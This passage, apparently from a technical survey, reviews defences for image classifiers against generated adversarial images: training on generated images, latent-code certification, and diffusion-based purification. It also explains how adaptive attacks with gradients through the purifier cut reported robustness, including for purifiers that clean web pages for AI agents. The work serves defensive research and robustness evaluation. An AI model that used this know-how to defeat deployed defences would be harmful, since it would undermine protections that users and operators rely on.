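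A hardened surrogate might also cause more label drift. Collins and colleagues note that guidance from an ordinary classifier often produces images that the classifier assigns to the requested class even though they don't look like it. Guidance from a classifier trained to resist noise produces images that look like the requested class. If an attacker used a hardened network to pull a tiger toward "toilet paper", the picture might end up containing realistic toilet paper. More networks and more people would then give the wrong answer. The same edit can thus add a shared feature and make the label unclear, and a transfer rate alone can't separate the two effects.

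### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The missing experiment would collect transfer results and human labels for the same images. For each attacked image, researchers would also generate a matching image without the attack, as Hu and colleagues did. They would test both images on ordinary classifiers and on models trained against multi-step attacks, after confirming those models' robustness with strong white-box tests. They would then ask people what each image shows, with "both" and "neither" among the possible answers, and recruit enough people to measure disagreement. The classes would have to be easy to tell apart.

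The analysis would keep only images whose twins the victim classified correctly and in which nearly everyone saw only the intended class. If the classifiers share a weakness, many of these images should still fool several of them, and the classifiers should often give the same wrong answer. If unclear images cause most of the transfer, the success rate should be much lower for these images and should rise as people disagree more about what an image shows.

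Song and colleagues tested transfer on images of digits whose labels people had confirmed, but the test met only part of this design. Small pictures of digits also contain little background from which a network could learn a shortcut.

To test specifically for shortcuts, researchers would also have to remove the suspected cue. If several classifiers call a school bus a snowplow because of the snow, replacing the snow with dry road should correct all of them, while people should see a bus in both pictures. Adding snow to other pictures of buses should cause the same error. Collins and colleagues did not make these edits, but their gradient maps suggest which details to change.

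## Whether defences can be extended to generated images

Adversarial training and certification both start from a perturbation set, the changes that the classifier should withstand. Most developers choose all changes within a norm limit, but they could instead choose the images that a generator can produce. Settling the dispute requires knowing whether such a defence also withstands generators and attacks that its developers did not use, because an attacker can always switch to them.

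Developers have tried training on generated images, certifying a region of the latent code, and regenerating every input before classifying it.

### Training on generated images

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on equal numbers of clean images and images from their StyleGAN attack. For variety, they changed only a few layers of the generator at a time, so some images differed in viewpoint or layout and others only in color. To avoid unrealistic images, they discarded any that took more than ten steps to fool the classifier.

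The classifier sorted LSUN photographs into ten kinds of scene. The table compares it with one trained on PGD images and another trained on images from a perceptual attack, which limits perceptual distance instead of an Lp norm.

| Attack | Trained on PGD images | Trained on perceptual attack images | Trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 72.4% | 89.5% |
| StyleGAN attack | 6.3% | 18.3% | 78.4% |
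| PGD | 56.7% | 40.1% | 39.4% |
| Spatial distortion | 5.1% | 46.3% | 47.8% |
| Recoloring | 37.9% | 42.5% | 52.3% |
| Perceptual attack | 2.8% | 30.1% | 28.9% |

PGD training hardly helped against the StyleGAN attack, which had reduced the original classifier's accuracy to 0 percent. Training on generated images raised accuracy under that attack to 78.4 percent, and accuracy on clean photographs rose from 88.9 to 89.5 percent.

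The protection carried over to attacks that use no generator. The classifier trained on generated images averaged 42.1 percent accuracy on the four attacks that were new to it, while the PGD-trained classifier averaged 13.0 percent on its own four. Those averages cover different attacks, but the gap is about the same on the three that were new to both (43.0 against 15.3 percent). This benefit may not require a generator, however. A classifier trained on perceptual attack images did about as well as the one trained on generated images against PGD and spatial distortion, though it was much less accurate on clean photographs.

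The 78.4 percent figure probably overstates how well the defence works, because the test used the same generator and the same kind of attack as the training. It is also unclear from the description whether Poursaeed and colleagues made new images against the hardened classifier or reused images that had fooled the original one. Reusing images would make this a transfer test, which is much easier to pass. In Dunn and colleagues' more demanding MNIST experiment, a generator retrained after every round could still fool the classifier after 30 rounds, though nobody checked the labels.

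### Robustness in the latent code and in the pixels

Training on a generator's outputs may improve a classifier in a different way from norm-bounded training. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) separated the two using a manifold, the set of images that the data source could produce. Ordinary adversarial examples lie outside this set. When they searched for the closest image on the manifold to each example, they almost always found the original image.

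They define an on-manifold adversarial example of an image with class y as an altered image x̃ for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

f is the classifier and p is the true probability of a class given the image. The second condition rules out label drift by definition. Nobody knows p for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class and assumed it would produce only images of that class.

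They could avoid this approximation on an artificial dataset of the letters A to J, in which a program draws each letter in one of 1,000 typefaces and then shifts, rotates, scales and shears it. As they increased the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and the success rate of attacks on the latent code fell together, while the success rate of norm-bounded attacks hardly changed. They concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, the ability to classify new images from the same source. This supports the skeptics' view that many errors on generated images are ordinary test errors, which more data can reduce.

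On-manifold adversarial training uses the usual min-max problem but searches for the worst change ζ to the latent code z:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(θ, G(z + ζ), y) ]

G is the generator, and η limits the change to each number in the latent code. On the letters, this training reduced test error, especially with few training images. The benefit shrank on handwritten characters and largely disappeared on pictures of clothing, where the generators imitated the data less well. Searching over rotations, shifts and similar transformations instead of latent codes restored the benefit.

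Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tried on-manifold training on photographs. They trained StyleGAN on about 69,000 ImageNet pictures from ten broad classes, then replaced every picture with the closest match the generator could produce, so that the resulting dataset lies exactly on the generator's manifold. They trained several ResNet-50 networks on this dataset, limiting pixel changes to 4/255 and latent code changes to 0.02. The table shows accuracy on the test pictures.

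| Training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent-code attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Each kind of training protected mainly against its own attack. Training on latent-code attacks made the network more accurate on unattacked pictures but left it defenseless against small pixel changes. Even against the attack it had trained on, with the same generator and the same limit, it was only 27.5 percent accurate. It also misclassified about a fifth of the unattacked pictures, so more data might still help, but training on this generator's outputs left the network much less accurate on attacked pictures than on unattacked ones.

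Compared with pixel training alone, training on both attacks lowered accuracy under PGD on pixels by about one point and raised it under the latent-code attack by 13 points. Training on both also helped against attacks that neither kind of training included. Accuracy under simulated fog rose from 19.8 to 31.8 percent, and on the original photographs, which the generator cannot reproduce exactly, it rose from 23.3 to 36.3 percent.

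These results conflict with those of Poursaeed and colleagues, whose classifier kept 39.4 percent accuracy under PGD without training on pixel attacks. Lin and colleagues altered only StyleGAN's style code, while Poursaeed and colleagues also altered its noise variables, which control fine detail, and this may have prepared their classifier for pixel attacks. Their PGD test may also have been weaker.

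### Smoothing over a learned set of changes

A developer who wants a proof can apply randomized smoothing to the latent code instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, first collected pairs of pictures in which one is an altered version of the other, for example a clear photograph and the same photograph in fog. They trained a generator g to turn the original x into altered versions, with a latent code z that determines the alteration. The learned perturbation set is then

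S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The limit ε applies to the code, so the pixels may change a great deal. To certify a prediction, Wong and Kolter draw random codes z from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, generate an altered picture g(z, x) from each, and have the classifier label it. They count the votes as Cohen and colleagues did, but with 10,000 samples instead of 100,000. If the lower bound pA on the leading class's share is above one half, the certified radius is R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

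This guarantees that the same class wins the vote among the pictures g(u + z, x) for any code u with a norm below R, apart from the usual 0.1 percent chance that the certificate is wrong.

That guarantee is limited because the vote depends on the original photograph x, and someone who receives only the foggy version has neither x nor u. If they run the procedure on the foggy picture, the generator adds new alterations to it, and the vote may change. Pixel smoothing avoids this problem because adding noise to an altered image produces the same distribution of noisy copies as the original, shifted by the alteration.

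Wong and Kolter tested the method on CIFAR-10 with twelve kinds of corruption, including blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression. The learned set needed a radius of 28 to include every corrupted picture in a validation set, but half lay within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. At the highest noise level, 39.4 percent of test pictures had a correct prediction certified to a radius of 3.9. None had one certified to 10.2, which would have required a unanimous vote. A radius of 3.9 includes most pictures with defocus blur or JPEG compression, but those with frost, fog or snow mostly lie beyond 5.

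Adversarial training over the same learned set gives no proof of robustness but worked better in tests. Under attacks on the latent code with a limit of 10.2, the resulting classifier kept 55.6 percent accuracy, compared with 23.6 percent for the better of two norm-bounded models and 10.1 percent for an ordinary one. Wong and Kolter call this unsurprising, since the other models had not trained on the corruptions. Their classifier was also 89.9 percent accurate on three kinds of corruption it had never seen, compared with 68.1 percent for the ordinary model. These images were not adversarial, and the new corruptions resembled some of the old ones. Still, a better perturbation set helped when the developer knew roughly what changes to expect.

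The learned set can also include pictures that it shouldn't. Wong and Kolter proved that good training places a close match to each observed alteration inside the set, but their theory does not limit how far its other members can deviate. In a second experiment, they learned lighting changes from 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. At the full radius, attacks began to produce dark shadows over parts of the scene. If a shadow hides the object, a certificate that the classifier's answer stays the same is no longer desirable.

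### Certifying a line through the latent code

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, replaced sampling with an exact calculation. Their method, GCert, certifies that a classifier f gives one answer along a straight line in a generator's latent code:

f(G(z + t·s)) = f(G(z)) for every t between 0 and a chosen maximum.

The code z reproduces the starting image, and the direction s represents one kind of change, such as rotating a digit or closing a person's eyes. GCert requires each direction to change only one property, and to change it gradually. Yuan and colleagues find separate directions from the generator's derivatives and retrain the generator with an extra penalty on sudden changes between two codes.

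GCert then treats the generator and the classifier as one network. If every layer is piecewise linear (made of linear pieces joined together), the straight line bends into a chain of straight segments as it passes through the layers. GCert can check every segment, so it covers all of the infinitely many images along the line without sampling error. For small MNIST classifiers, this took less than four seconds per image. The most robust classifier kept its answer up to an average rotation of 90 degrees, and the least robust up to 41 degrees.

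If the answer changes along part of a line, GCert can also calculate bounds on how much of the line keeps the original answer. In a face recognition test, the answer stayed the same along at least 95.0 percent of the line on average when hair color changed, but along only 60.3 to 69.7 percent when the eyes closed or glasses appeared.

A line covers very little of the latent space. Song and colleagues' attack can change every number in the latent code at once, so it can leave a certified line immediately. Another limitation is that the certificate applies to the generated image G(z), which may differ slightly from the photograph the user wanted to certify.

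Both latent certificates depend on what the generator has learned. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GCert cannot certify changes absent from its generator's training data, such as an attacker opening a person's eyes when the training images show only closed ones. They consider this attack outside the scope of certification and suggest retraining the generator on the missing images. But an attacker with a different generator can produce images that the developer did not foresee and that no certificate of this kind covers.

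It is easier to check whether a norm-bounded certificate applies to an altered picture than whether a latent certificate does. For a norm-bounded certificate, anyone who has the original and the altered picture can subtract one from the other. For a latent certificate, they would have to find a latent code that reproduces the altered picture, which may not exist.

### Regenerating the input before classifying it

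Purification leaves the classifier as it is and cleans each incoming image. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds some noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes with it. Kollovieh and colleagues used the parts of their attack, ScoreAG, to build another purifier. It starts from pure noise and generates a new picture while a guidance term pulls it toward the input. The pull must be strong enough that the new picture resembles the input, but not so strong that it also reproduces the attacker's changes.

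On CIFAR-10, Kollovieh and colleagues report that under ScoreAG, DiffPure reached 88.6 percent accuracy and their own purifier 90.7 percent, while adversarially trained models reached between 38 and 48 percent. They attribute purification's lead to a difference in the attacker's access. Against the adversarially trained models, the attacker could use the gradients of the whole defense. Against the purifiers, the attacker could use only the bare classifier, so the search for adversarial images did not reward changes that would survive purification.

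A fair test also gives the attacker gradients through the purifier, but these are difficult to compute. The purifier's random noise changes from one run to the next, so attackers average the gradient over several runs. An exact gradient also takes a lot of memory, because the purifier runs the diffusion model many times. Some tests therefore approximate it, but *NADD* (2026), which presents another purifier, warns that the adjoint method, a common approximation, can overstate robust accuracy.

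*DiffAttack* (2023), a different method from Chen, Chen and colleagues' photo-editing attack of the same name, dealt with the memory problem by computing the gradient one segment of the process at a time. It also favours changes that push the purifier's intermediate images off course, and it beat earlier attacks on purifiers by a large margin.

Later tests confirmed how much the gradient matters. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was originally reported as 70.64 percent. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that it fell to 16.8 percent in a later evaluation that removed the effect of randomness. That test is harsher than most real attacks, since an attacker usually can't predict the purifier's noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares attacks with the randomness left in place. An attack with poor gradients left a diffusion purifier at 69 percent accuracy.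 With gradients through the whole defence, accuracy on 64 images that the system had classified correctly fell to an average of 28.1 percent. This second attack took two data-centre GPUs two days, which may explain why weaker tests are common.

*FlowPure* (2025) introduces a purifier based on a related kind of generative model and reaches the same conclusion about its own method and its competitors. All lost much of their accuracy when the attacker had access to the purifier, and none was practical in that setting.

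*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested purifiers that clean web pages for AI agents. Running the attack longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points, although the test covered only 20 pages. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 128/255, two purifiers kept 30 and 35 percent accuracy on ten pages. With a limit that large, the remaining accuracy probably reflects guessing or an incomplete attack more than robustness.

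The white-box figures in these tests are for pixel attacks, so they do not directly show how well purifiers handle generated images. But an attacker who can make any change can also make small pixel changes, so a purifier's worst-case accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than against one limited to those changes.

Generated images may also be harder to purify. A purifier moves its input toward pictures that are likely under its diffusion model, and a picture from another diffusion model may already be likely under it. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), four earlier purifiers appear to have kept only 21.6 to 26.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AdvDiff, compared with more than 95 percent without an attack. DiffPure had the lowest accuracy of the four, far below its 88.6 percent under ScoreAG. Label drift may explain part of the lost accuracy,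 because a purifier cannot restore a class that the image never showed.

### What drifted labels do to a defense

Training on generated images requires a label for each one, and developers normally use the intended class. If an image meant to show a 3 actually shows an 8, training pushes a classifier that correctly labels it 8 towards labelling it 3. This problem can grow as the defence improves, because such images make up a larger share of a more accurate classifier's apparent errors.

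Poursaeed and colleagues may have observed the effect when they trained classifiers on images made with Song and colleagues' attack. Accuracy on those images rose from 13–16 percent to 84–86 percent, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points. On MNIST, the error rate on clean digits more than tripled, from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Workers disagreed with the intended class of Poursaeed and colleagues' own StyleGAN images only about 1 percent of the time, and training on those images slightly raised clean accuracy.

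Poursaeed and colleagues blame the loss on poor image quality, which they trace partly to the attack's requirement that two classifiers disagree. That can't be the whole explanation if they used the original settings, because Song and colleagues had switched off the second classifier on MNIST. Label drift better explains the loss on MNIST. People saw the intended class in only about 85 percent of the digits that Song and colleagues made against Mądry and colleagues' network, so a classifier that learned to give the intended class every time would be wrong on many of them. Removing the drifted images before training could separate the effect of drift from that of poor image quality, but Poursaeed and colleagues did not test this.

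A certificate that the prediction stays the same along a line or within a latent radius is useful only if the correct class stays the same too. Tramèr and colleagues had already found that the correct class can change within norm limits on MNIST.

Developers can reduce drift by stopping the search early, as Poursaeed and colleagues did, or by using a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did. Wong and Kolter started with more reliable labels, because each corrupted picture came from a photograph whose class they knew. All these precautions restrict the images the classifier trains on, but an attacker does not have to follow the same restrictions.
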